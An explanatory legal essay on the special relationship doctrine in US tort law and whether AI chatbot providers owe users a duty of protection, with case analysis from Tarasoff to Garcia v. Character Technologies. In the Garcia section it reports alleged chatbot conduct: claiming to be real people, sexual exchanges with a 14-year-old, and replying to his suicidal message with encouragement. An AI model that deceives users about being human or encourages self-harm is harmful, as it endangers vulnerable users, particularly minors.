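# The special relationship doctrine in tort law and AI providers' duty to protect

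## When does American tort law require someone to protect a stranger or control another person?

American tort law, the body of rules under which an injured person can sue another for compensation, generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger or to stop one adult from hurting another, however easy that would be. The special relationship doctrine is an exception. A special relationship is a tie that legally obliges one party to protect the other, or to control the other for the safety of third parties. Bus companies have such a tie with their passengers, and therapists with their patients. The doctrine has lately attracted attention because of AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or offer them to users as a service. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) points out that these companies may come to hold information suggesting that a user, or someone the user means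 to attack, is at serious risk. Whether they must then act depends partly on rules that judges developed for innkeepers and psychiatrists.

Most of the relevant lawsuits are for negligence, which requires the plaintiff to prove duty, breach, causation and damages. Duty is the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward someone. Without it, even a careless defendant is not liable for negligence. Judges, not juries, decide whether a duty exists, often very early in the case, on a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts). At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Two of the three leading California cases below reached the state's supreme court this way, so the facts in those two are allegations.

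### The no-duty-to-rescue rule

Lawyers have traditionally explained the rule by distinguishing misfeasance from nonfeasance. Misfeasance is conduct that creates or increases a risk to someone, and nonfeasance is failure to protect someone from a risk that one did not create. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk must use reasonable care, but a person who did not create the risk generally has no duty to protect others from it, which is known as the no-duty-to-rescue rule.

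Suppose a speedboat hits a swimmer, who begins to drown in view of a bystander, a lifeguard and the boat's driver. The bystander has no duty in tort to help, even if the bystander is a strong swimmer with a rope and refusing would be morally wrong. The lifeguard must act, because the beach's operator has a special relationship with the bathers it invites in, and the lifeguard has taken on the job of watching them. The driver must also act, even without a special relationship, because the driver's own conduct created the danger. A driver who steered carelessly is liable for the collision itself. Even a driver who realises only afterwards that the boat has put someone at unreasonable risk must use reasonable care to prevent the harm.

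The driver's case also shows why the terms "misfeasance" and "nonfeasance" can mislead. A driver who sits in the idling boat and watches does as little physically as the bystander. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court called the terms imprecise for this reason. It said the proper question is whether the defendant's entire conduct created a risk of harm, regardless of whether the particular failure was an act or an omission. For example, a motorist's failure to brake is not a failure to rescue, even though it is an omission.

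The same court described the rule in 1976 as morally questionable. In *Brown* the justices gave three reasons for its survival: people should be free to choose whether to help a stranger; it is hard to define how much unselfishness the law could require; and when fifty people might have helped and none did, it is hard to decide which of them should be liable. The rule has exceptions apart from special relationships. Someone who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care, and a legislature can impose a duty by statute.

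### The relationships on the lists

The usual starting point for the exceptions is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of common-law rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it but don't have to. The relevant editions are the Second Restatement, in a volume published in 1965, and the Third, in a part published in 2012.

Under the no-duty-to-rescue rule in §314 of the Second Restatement, knowing that someone needs help does not by itself oblige a person to give it. Section 315 likewise imposes no duty to control a third person's conduct to prevent him from physically harming another, unless one of two special relationships exists. Under §315(a), the relationship is between the defendant and the dangerous person, and it obliges the defendant to control him. Under §315(b), the relationship is between the defendant and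 the potential victim, and it gives the victim a right to protection. Either is enough. For example, a hotel guest attacked by an intruder relies on §315(b), because the hotel has a relationship with the guest and none with the intruder.

Section 314A lists the main relationships that create a duty to protect a victim. A common carrier, such as a bus line, has a duty to protect its passengers, an innkeeper its guests, and a possessor of land open to the public those who enter at his invitation. Anyone who takes custody of another person and so deprives them of the normal opportunities to protect themselves, as a jailer does, has the same duty. All four must also give first aid to someone in their charge who is ill or hurt, so §314A is an exception to the rescue rule as well as to the rule about third parties.

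Sections 316 to 319 do the corresponding work for ties to a dangerous person:

- A parent must use reasonable care to control a minor child (§316), if the parent has reason to know that control is possible and should know that it is needed.
- An employer must control an employee even outside the scope of the job (§317), but only while the employee is on the employer's premises or using the employer's property.
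- A possessor of land or chattels (movable property, such as a car) who lets someone else use them must control that person's use (§318), but only if the possessor is present.
- Anyone who takes charge of a person whom he knows or should know to be likely to cause bodily harm must use reasonable care to control that person (§319). Secure hospitals and prisons are the standard examples.

All of these duties involve power over the other person. The employer's duty ends roughly where the employer's authority does, and the car owner has a duty only when present to intervene.

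Section 37 of the Third Restatement keeps the general rule but defines it by risk. A person whose conduct has not put someone else at risk of physical or emotional harm owes them no duty of care unless an affirmative duty applies. Section 40 lists the special relationships with the victim: common carriers and passengers; innkeepers and guests; businesses and others who hold their premises open to the public and the people lawfully there; employers and employees who are in imminent danger or helpless at work; schools and students; landlords and tenants; and custodians and those in their custody. Schools and landlords are the main additions, since the earlier edition already covered employers in a separate section, §314B.

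Section 41 covers relationships with the person who poses the danger. Its list is shorter: parents and dependent children, custodians and those in their custody, employers and employees when the job facilitates the harm, and mental-health professionals and patients. It does not separately list possessors of land or chattels. The mental-health entry is new, and it differs importantly from the others because a psychologist who sees a patient for an hour a week has no custody of him and little authority over him. Under both sections, the duty is one of reasonable care and covers only risks that arise within the scope of the relationship.

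Neither edition's lists are exhaustive. The drafters of §314A took no position on whether other relationships might create similar duties, but noted in a comment that the law was moving slowly toward a duty in any relation of dependence. Sections 40 and 41 introduce their lists with the word "include", which leaves courts free to add to them, though courts do so sparingly. Tran's *Like It or Not* (2025), a study of claims that social media companies should have warned their users of dangers, found that judges are generally reluctant to extend the doctrine to that setting and that the factors they weigh vary by jurisdiction.

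### *Tarasoff*

The mental-health entry in §41 goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a California Supreme Court case about a killing. According to the complaints, Prosenjit Poddar was a voluntary outpatient at a hospital of the University of California at Berkeley in August 1969. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore, with the agreement of two psychiatrists, decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and wrote to the campus police for help. Officers picked Poddar up, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and ordered that Moore's notes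 be destroyed and that no one try to confine Poddar. No one warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and killed her on October 27, shortly after she returned.

Her parents sued the therapists, the police officers and the university. The trial judge dismissed the case. The California Supreme Court revived it in 1974 and described the therapist's obligation as a duty to warn. The court then reheard the case and replaced that opinion in 1976, this time describing the obligation as a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Warning the victim is one way to do this. Calling the police may be another, and some cases may require something else.

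Justice Mathew Tobriner, writing for the majority, began from the general principle that people owe a duty of care to anyone whom their conduct foreseeably endangers. He accepted that the common law also requires a special relationship when avoiding the harm means controlling another person or warning about him, and he turned to §315. The therapists had no relationship with Tatiana, so §315(b) did not apply, but they did have one with Poddar. In the earlier California cases, the defendant had a relationship with both the dangerous person and the victim. Tobriner saw no logical reason to require both. He noted that courts elsewhere had held doctors liable to people who caught a contagious disease from a patient, where the doctor had failed to diagnose it or to warn the family. The case closest to the facts was a federal one from North Dakota, in which the Veterans Administration had placed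 a mental patient on a farm without telling the farmer about his history. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her, and the court held the government liable.

The majority drew from these materials the rule now known as the *Tarasoff* duty. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the foreseeable victim. A statute shielded the defendants, as public employees, from liability for failing to confine Poddar, so only the claim for failure to warn remained.

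Control plays surprisingly little part in this reasoning. Poddar came to the clinic voluntarily and could have stopped coming, so it is hard to say that Moore had taken charge of him in the sense of §319. The police did have him in physical custody for a while, but the court found that they owed Tatiana no warning because they had no special relationship with either her or Poddar. The decision seems to rest on the therapists' professional relationship with Poddar combined with what they had learned through it. Yet in *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court described a relationship under this branch as one that entails an ability to control the dangerous person. The two accounts do not fit together well, because a defendant who knows a great deal about someone but can do little to restrain him might owe a duty under the first and not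 under the second.

Two justices dissented outright. Justice William Clark argued that the ruling would lead to more deaths by weakening confidentiality. Stigma already makes troubled people hesitate to seek treatment, he reasoned, and they would hesitate more if a psychiatrist might report them. Those who came would hold back the thoughts that treatment has to reach, and if patients did speak openly, a warning would destroy the trust that therapy depends on. Clark also argued that many patients voice threats, very few carry them out, and psychiatrists cannot tell which ones will. He cited an episode in which psychiatrists had judged 989 people too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court decision forced the transfer of all of them to such hospitals, only seven committed or threatened acts serious enough to require sending them back over the next year. Clark expected that therapists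 facing lawsuits would warn too often or commit harmless people to be safe, and that the resulting failures of treatment would produce a net increase in violence. He also thought that California's legislature had already settled the matter in favour of confidentiality in its statute on mental-health commitment.

The majority answered that the lives that might be saved justified the risk of unnecessary warnings, and that the feared damage to therapy was speculative. Tobriner wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The therapist should still be discreet and disclose only what is necessary to avert the danger. Prediction was easier for the majority to address than it would have been in most cases, because Moore allegedly had predicted the killing. Justice Stanley Mosk concurred on that ground alone. He thought that the "should have determined" half of the rule led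 into "the wonderland of clairvoyance," and he would have confined the duty to therapists who actually foresee violence.

Later evidence on confidentiality has favored the majority. In 2018 the California court cited a review, written twenty-five years after *Tarasoff*, which had found no evidence so far that patients were avoiding therapy or speaking less freely. This does not show that the duty does no harm, since people who never seek treatment are hard to count, but it is evidence against the large and visible damage that Clark predicted.

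### What the states made of it

Courts soon narrowed the duty. In 1976 the *Tarasoff* majority had declined to require that the therapist know who the victim is, noting that a moment's reflection will sometimes reveal the victim's identity. The firm requirement of an identifiable victim came later, though many summaries now attribute it to *Tarasoff* itself. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood and then killed one. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn. A federal court in Colorado ruled similarly in *Brady v. Hopper*, the suit against the psychiatrist of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981. According to *The Duty to Warn and the Liability of Mental Health Care Providers*, the judge found no duty without specific threats against identifiable victims.

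California's legislature codified the duty in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist can be liable for failing to protect others from a patient only if the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This gave Mosk most of what he had wanted, since the duty now depended on what the patient said rather than on what a competent therapist should have inferred. A 2013 amendment dropped the word "warn" and left a duty to protect. Lior explains that therapists satisfy this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

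Other states followed unevenly. By Lior's April 2026 count, 29 states have a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 have what she calls a permissive duty, and four have none. In the permissive states, a therapist may break confidence to prevent violence but is not required to, so a victim's family has no *Tarasoff* duty to rely on. Coverys, a liability insurer, puts Florida, Texas and Oregon in this group and, relying on the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists Maine, Nevada, North Carolina and North Dakota as the four with no duty. Earlier surveys put the number of states with a mandatory duty between 27 and 33, partly because the surveyors disagreed about how to classify them.

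The statutes also differ in what triggers the duty. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counted 37 states with legislation. Some of these laws are triggered by imminent danger and others by serious danger, and only some require a specific threat. Psychiatrists had lobbied for these laws because they risked liability whether or not they warned. At least one had been held liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a *Tarasoff* warning.

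### California's two steps

*Tarasoff* left unclear how special relationships relate to the policy factors that Tobriner quoted alongside §315. Those factors come from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 decision on the duties of landowners. They are the foreseeability of the harm, the certainty that the plaintiff was hurt, the closeness of the connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. California's lower courts disagreed about the question for decades. Some required both a special relationship and support from the factors. Others treated the factors as sufficient for a duty even without a special relationship, and a few merged the two inquiries.

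*Brown* settled whether the *Rowland* factors alone can create a duty to protect. Three athletes alleged that their taekwondo coach had sexually abused them as teenagers, and that USA Taekwondo, which governs the sport, and the United States Olympic Committee, which oversees USA Taekwondo, had negligently failed to protect them. The lower appeals court let the claim against USA Taekwondo proceed because it had registered the coach, disciplined him and eventually banned him, and so could control him. The court dismissed the claim against the Olympic Committee, which could regulate USA Taekwondo but had no comparable control over the coach and no relationship with the athletes that would lead them to expect its protection. The athletes asked the supreme court to find a duty from the *Rowland* factors alone.

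The California Supreme Court refused to let the *Rowland* factors create a duty to protect, however foreseeable the harm or light the burden of preventing it. A court must first find a special relationship or some other circumstance that creates an affirmative duty. It then uses *Rowland* only to decide whether policy calls for limiting that duty. The justices took no position on whether the lower court had judged the two organisations correctly.

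The second step can defeat a claim that has passed the first. The court's example was a landlord whose tenant was hit in a gang shooting at a mobile-home park. Landlord and tenant are in a special relationship, but the court had held that the landlord had no duty to refuse to rent to suspected gang members. Such a duty would lead to discrimination by race and appearance and would probably not prevent many shootings. At this step courts consider whole categories of cases, leaving the details of a particular defendant's conduct until they decide whether the duty was breached.

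*Regents*, decided three years earlier, followed the same order and shows how a court adds a relationship to the list. Damon Thompson, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), heard voices and believed that other students were insulting him. University staff knew of this for months. They sent him for treatment, moved him to another dormitory, later expelled him from university housing, and discussed him at weekly meetings. In October 2009 he stabbed Katherine Rosen, who worked beside him in a chemistry laboratory. She survived and sued. The California Supreme Court had never decided whether universities have a duty to protect their adult students from one another. The state's lower appeals courts had rejected claims by students assaulted or raped by fellow students in connection with dormitory drinking parties, and courts in other states had split.

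To decide whether universities have a special relationship with their students, the California Supreme Court looked at what established special relationships have in common. One party depends on the other for protection, and the other has superior control over the means of providing it. The second party owes the duty to a limited group, not the public at large, which is why police officers have no special relationship with the citizens of their district, even when they know of a danger to a specific person. Many of these relationships also especially benefit the party that bears the duty, as a hotel benefits from its guests. The court found that universities fit this pattern because students depend on them for a safe place to learn, and universities make the rules, employ the counsellors and campus police, and can discipline or remove students.

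The court then went through the *Rowland* factors and found no reason to withhold the duty. Campus shootings had made such attacks foreseeable. The added burden would be small, because UCLA already had a team that assessed threatening students and had advertised its campus as one of the safest in the country. UCLA argued that liability would push universities to expel troubled students or drop their counselling services, and the justices conceded that it might at the margin.

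The court limited the new duty to foreseeable violence during curricular activities. It expressly left open whether UCLA also had a duty to *control* Thompson, so the decision rests entirely on the university's relationship with the victim. The ruling did not mean that Rosen had won, because the lower courts still had to decide whether UCLA had acted reasonably. Her claim against one of Thompson's psychologists had already failed under section 43.92, the statute that requires a threat against an identifiable victim.

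These rules apply to defendants who did not create the danger. The court added in a footnote to *Brown* that the no-duty rule does not protect a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk to the plaintiff, and that such a plaintiff need not prove a special relationship.

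## Does a claim against an AI provider need a special relationship at all?

A plaintiff who can show that the provider itself created the danger does not need a special relationship. The footnote in *Brown* reflects the general principle in §7 of the Third Restatement that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to use reasonable care. Courts may withhold or limit that duty only in exceptional cases, where some policy justifies doing so for a whole class of defendants. California has the same default in section 1714 of its Civil Code. A provider that created the risk must therefore give the court a reason to excuse it from the ordinary duty, whereas a plaintiff who relies on a special relationship must establish an exception to the no-duty-to-rescue rule.

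Often somebody else's wrongdoing comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Under Section 19 of the Third Restatement, the defendant's conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, the improper conduct of a third person or of the plaintiff. For example, a removal firm that leaves a customer's front door open overnight can be negligent because it gave a thief the chance to steal. Section 19 does not itself create a duty, but it explains why a defendant who already has one cannot always defend itself by blaming someone else's wrongdoing.

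California's best-known example is *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.*, which the state supreme court decided unanimously in 1975, the year before *Tarasoff*. A rock radio station with a large teenage audience offered a prize to the first listener to find a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him toward his next stop, and one of them forced another car off the highway, killing its only occupant. The station argued that it had merely failed to protect the victim from reckless drivers, with whom it had no special relationship. The court disagreed because the broadcast had stimulated the recklessness, and the station could have foreseen that young listeners who missed the prize at one stop would race to the next. It upheld a jury's verdict against the station even though the station had acted only through speech.

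### Platforms and devices

Later courts have read *Weirum* narrowly. The California Court of Appeal gave the fullest explanation in *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2022). Three women used the Uber app to order rides home after nights out in Los Angeles. Before their drivers arrived, men with Uber decals on their cars picked them up, abducted them and raped them. The men had no connection with Uber, which let anyone print the decal from its website. According to the complaint, Uber had known about this scheme for years, paid victims confidential settlements, and kept advertising itself as a safe way home for women who had been drinking.

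The women first argued that they had a special relationship with Uber. The court refused to treat them as a carrier's passengers, because Uber had no control over their movements or surroundings while they waited in the street. It also found the website's statements about safe pickups too vague to be a contractual promise of protection.

They also argued that Uber's business model had created the danger. The court asked whether the third party's misconduct was "a necessary component" of what the defendant did. In *Weirum* it was, because the teenagers did exactly what the station had encouraged them to do. The court contrasted *Weirum* with *Sakiyama v. AMF Bowling Centers*, in which teenagers crashed after leaving an all-night rave. The venue had given them an opportunity to take drugs and stay up too late, but it had not urged them to do either. Similarly, Uber's app may have made the crimes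 easier, and the crimes may have been foreseeable, but neither was enough. The app also gave each woman her driver's name, photograph and number plate, which she could have used to spot an impostor. A federal judge had earlier accepted that much the same allegations could amount to misfeasance, but the appeals court expressly disagreed.

*Uber* is much stricter than §19. Under the Restatement's wording, conduct that foreseeably permits a crime can be negligent. A California court applying *Uber* considers foreseeability only after finding a special relationship or misfeasance, and providing an opportunity for crime is not misfeasance.

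In *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc.* (2019), Judge Dorothy Nelson had reached a similar result for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Wesley Greer had become addicted to opioids after a sports injury. On Experience Project, a website where people posted anonymously in groups on any subject, he asked where he could buy heroin in Jacksonville. The site emailed him when a dealer posted in the same group. Greer bought heroin from the dealer, and the fentanyl in it killed him the next day. His mother alleged that the site's algorithms analysed what users wrote and steered them toward drug-related groups.

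Nelson decided the case mainly on Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability as publishers of information provided by others, but also found no duty of care. The site's recommendations and notifications worked the same way in every group, whether its members discussed dogs or heroin, so in her view they had not made Greer worse off. She added that no website could function if carrying users' messages regardless of their content created a duty.

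In *Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a device maker for different reasons. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling application, crashed into the Modisette family's car on a Texas highway, killing one daughter and seriously injuring the other three family members. The family argued that Apple should have equipped the phone with technology to lock drivers out of FaceTime. The court found no duty because the connection between the phone's design and the crash was tenuous and because a duty would burden both Apple and the community. Both are *Rowland* factors. A court may therefore limit the ordinary duty even when a provider's product plainly played some part in an injury.

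Plaintiffs who relied on special relationships have done no better against online platforms. In 2025, Tran found no court that had recognised such a relationship between a social media company and an injured user. In one case she describes, two men used a modelling website to find women, whom they drugged and raped. The site's owner allegedly knew about the men before they attacked the plaintiff. The judge still found no duty to warn her, reasoning that the company knew of a danger to its members at large and that too many warnings would lose their effect. In another case, a man Mary Kay Beckman had met on Match.com stabbed her months after she stopped seeing him. Her claim failed partly because using the service had not limited her ability to protect herself.

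In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), young users and their parents sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They alleged that the companies designed endless feeds, notifications at all hours and unpredictably timed rewards to keep children using the platforms for as long as possible. They also alleged that the children became addicted and that some developed depression or eating disorders or harmed themselves. The companies demurred, arguing among other things that they had no special relationship with their users.

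Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the negligence claim proceed without deciding whether the social media companies had a special relationship with the plaintiffs. The complaint alleged that the companies' own conduct had hurt the plaintiffs, and under section 1714 that was enough. She relied on *Hacala v. Bird Rides*, a recent appeal in which a pedestrian tripped at dusk over a badly parked rental scooter. A customer had left it there, but the company could track its scooters, had failed to remove that one, and had not fitted adequate lights. Kuhl then applied the *Rowland* factors and found no reason to excuse the social media companies from a duty of care. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had intended the heavy use that harmed them and knew the risks from their own research. The companies also had complete control over how the platforms worked.

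The result can be reconciled with *Dyroff* and *Uber*. Greer died of a drug that a dealer sold him, and the women in *Uber* were victims of men who had no connection to the company. The children in the *Social Media Cases* alleged that the platforms' features had harmed them directly, regardless of what other users posted. Kuhl's ruling carries less weight, however, because she is a trial judge and must follow published California appellate decisions such as *Uber* and *Modisette*.

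### Hosted words and generated words

A chatbot provider differs from all of these platforms because its product writes the words the user reads. In *Dyroff*, Greer wrote the question and a drug dealer replied. Nelson compared the site to a blank text box and contrasted it with a room-rental website that had lost its immunity by making users answer discriminatory questions. If a chatbot had told Greer where to find heroin, the answer would have come from the company's own product rather than from a dealer's post.

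That difference affects two defences. The first is Section 230, which covers information provided by "another", and it is hard to see who that is when a company's own model composes the answer. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that no court had ruled by October 2025 on whether the statute covers AI-generated content. The second defence is that a neutral tool creates no risk. A chatbot's reply to a despairing teenager is not neutral in the way that a notification system treating every post alike is, because the model produces the substance of the reply. This puts the provider closer to the radio station in *Weirum*, which also produced its own content.

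Users contribute something to a chatbot's words. On Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, users can create a character by supplying a name, a description and a definition, though one complaint alleges that the characters still depend primarily on the company's programming and training data. Providers have also been reluctant to say whose words these are. Calvert (2025) noted in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* that the app's maker, Character Technologies, had based its free-speech defence partly on users' right to *receive* speech. That argument allows a court to avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

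Kuhl's ruling depends on a line between design and content. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called that line illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is stronger for chatbots than for social media. An endless feed is the same feature whatever it shows, but a chatbot's tendency to encourage self-harm appears only in its words. This creates a serious free speech problem under the First Amendment, but it is a much weaker argument against a duty of care. If the words are the provider's own, they are part of its conduct, and *Weirum* allows liability for words that create a danger.

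A better reply for providers is that generating an answer does not necessarily create a risk. A person who asks a general-purpose assistant about medicines or knives already has a purpose in mind and could probably have found the same information in a library, so the assistant may have added very little to the risk. The reasoning in *Uber* supports this by analogy. The court observed that bars, concerts and New Year's Eve parties all give people an opportunity to drink and then drive, yet California courts do not hold the hosts liable for creating that risk.

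This reply is persuasive when the system gives an ordinary answer that it would give to anyone. It is much less persuasive when the system urges the user on, supplies a plan he did not have, or talks him out of seeking help, because the system is then doing roughly what the radio station did. An older California case, *McCollum v. CBS*, supports this distinction. A man killed himself after listening to recorded music, and the claim failed in part because the music was not directed at urging listeners to commit suicide. Unlike a recording, a chatbot addresses one person and responds to what that person has just said.

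The reply has two further limits. The "necessary component" test concerns harm by third parties, and it is hard to apply to a user who harms himself, since the person the product influenced is also the victim. And how much a chatbot added to an existing danger is largely a question of causation, which usually goes to the jury. A provider could lose the argument about duty and still win at trial because the user would have done the same thing anyway.

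### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal trial court in Orlando faced several of these questions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, so the following facts are allegations.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing company policies on safety and fairness. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, offered chatbots that imitated human mannerisms. When asked, many of them insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children twelve and over.

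Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, but also to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist. Some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen and felt he had fallen in love with her. He withdrew to his bedroom, gave up basketball, and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

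On February 23, 2024, his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it (the order misprints the year of this date as 2025). He told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her, and it asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came home right then, it replied, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he shot himself, and he died within about an hour.

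His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her claims included negligence, product liability, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and wrongful death. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the emotional-distress claim. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request. Google remained a defendant because Garcia had adequately alleged that it supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted Character Technologies.

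Conway's analysis of duty is less than three pages long. The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway began with Florida's rule that a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless the defendant had a legal duty to prevent it. Under *Surloff v. Regions Bank*, someone who would ordinarily have no such duty can assume one by taking custody and control of the person.

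Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody or control of her son. She relied instead on the company's control over the app, which it had allegedly aimed at minors like him. Judge Conway responded that Garcia had cited no authority for basing a duty on control over an app. She pointed to *Kelley v. Beverly Hills Apartments*, in which a Florida appeals court explained that a hospital's duty to a patient rests solely on his confinement and on the hospital's ability to supervise, monitor and restrain him. A company that runs an app can do none of this in the physical sense meant in *Kelley*.

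But Conway then turned to *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision under which a duty arises whenever a human endeavour creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Florida lawyers call this the zone-of-risk test. She added a condition from *Aguila v. Hilton*, that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. The complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. She concluded that, by releasing it to the public, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. They therefore had a duty to reduce the risk or to see that others took sufficient precautions against it.

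So the company's control over its app helped establish a duty based on risk, though it had failed to establish one based on custody. *Garcia* is weak support for a special relationship between a chatbot company and its user. Conway found no authority for the plaintiff's version of that theory and based the duty on risk instead, so the case better supports the ordinary duty of those who create risks.

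The reasoning is thin even there. Conway did not explain how the zone-of-risk test fits with the Florida suicide cases she had just cited, which give custody so much weight. The most likely explanation is that those cases concern defendants who did nothing to create the danger, but she did not say so. Her version of the test is also very broad, since almost any widely used product creates some foreseeable risk that its maker could reduce. A California judge hearing the same claim would have to address *Modisette*, and probably the distinction in *Uber* between creating a risk and providing an opportunity.

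Unlike Kuhl, Conway treated the app as a product for product liability purposes, so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She held that the defendants could assert their users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

Goldman expected the defendants to contest much of this at summary judgment, the later stage when a judge considers evidence. Garcia's case settled instead. According to Peart and colleagues, the two companies reached an agreement in January 2026 with several families who had sued after teenagers killed themselves. Because the case settled, no appeals court has reviewed Conway's order.

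The order carries fairly little weight as precedent. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and only Florida's own courts can settle what Florida tort law requires. Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning, but it is brief, applying *McCain* to the facts in only three sentences. Conway also decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a duty. Garcia never had to prove that the app was dangerous, that the company knew it was, or that it caused her son's death. Plaintiffs elsewhere can still cite the order to show that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. Surviving that motion gives plaintiffs access to a company's internal documents and makes a settlement more likely.

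## Must an AI provider protect a user who is at risk of suicide?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between someone else's earlier carelessness and the death. They also usually find no duty to prevent it. In *McLaughlin v. Sullivan* (1983), a newly convicted man killed himself within twelve hours of entering jail, and his estate sued his lawyer for malpractice. New Hampshire's highest court relied on both grounds. It held that the lawyer's alleged failure to seek bail could not have caused the death, and that she had no duty to prevent it because she had neither custody of her client nor the training to foresee a suicide.

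In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court sorted the exceptions into two groups. A defendant may be liable for conduct that causes the suicide, as when a careless driver inflicts a head injury that leads to psychosis. A defendant may also be liable for failing to prevent a foreseeable suicide by someone with whom it has a special relationship, as a hospital has with a patient or a jail with a prisoner.

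Some courts define the first exception narrowly. In Massachusetts, it applies outside custody only if a physical impact leads to the suicide through an "uncontrollable impulse", delirium or frenzy. A conversation with a chatbot is not a physical impact, so plaintiffs would have to persuade a court to extend the exception. They have a reasonable argument, because the rule is based on the assumption that the person chose to die, and a psychosis caused by words may impair that choice as badly as one caused by a head injury. The argument is stronger for a user who became delusional while using a chatbot than for one who was already suicidal. The argument matters even to plaintiffs who use the risk-creation theory that succeeded in *Garcia*, since they must still prove causation.

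### From pastors to universities

The main obstacle in California to a duty based on a special relationship is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, who was 24, belonged to a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County whose pastors counselled members. In March 1979 he attempted suicide. Two pastors visited him in hospital, and he told each of them he was sorry he had not succeeded, but neither passed this on. He killed himself about two weeks after leaving hospital, and his parents sued the church and four pastors.

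A lower appeals court held that counsellors who are not therapists must refer suicidal people to someone qualified to help. The California Supreme Court reversed. It had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and psychiatrists caring for patients confined in psychiatric wards, and the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. They had also encouraged him to see doctors. Five physicians and a psychiatrist examined him in his last weeks, and his parents rejected advice to have him committed. The justices held that "knowledge of the danger" does not by itself create a special relationship. They feared that a duty to refer would discourage unpaid and religious counselling, and that people would stop confiding in counsellors who might have them committed.

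Psychiatrists, by contrast, can have a duty to take steps to prevent a patient's suicide even when the patient lives at home. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court said that parents had alleged a valid malpractice claim against a psychiatrist who knew their daughter was likely to attempt suicide and took no preventive measures. The parents lost because they had sued too late. In *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), the appeal depended on whether the duty applied, and the court confirmed that it did. A psychiatrist had treated William Kockelman for depression for 17 months before his suicide, and the trial judge had dismissed his widow's claim because Kockelman was an outpatient. The appeals court reinstated the claim because it found no reasonable basis for treating outpatients differently from hospital patients.

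The court in *Bellah* also refused to extend *Tarasoff* to patients who threaten only themselves, so the psychiatrist did not have to tell the parents what their daughter had disclosed, though he did have a duty to treat her competently.

*Eisel* went further than *Nally* on who owes a duty, and further than *Bellah* on disclosure. Nicole Eisel, 13, told friends at her Maryland school that she intended to kill herself. They told a school counsellor, who told Nicole's own counsellor. Both counsellors spoke to Nicole, who denied having said it, and neither told her parents. She died soon afterwards, away from school on a school holiday. According to Education Week (1994), *Eisel* was the first case in which a court found that school counsellors had a duty to try to prevent a student's threatened suicide.

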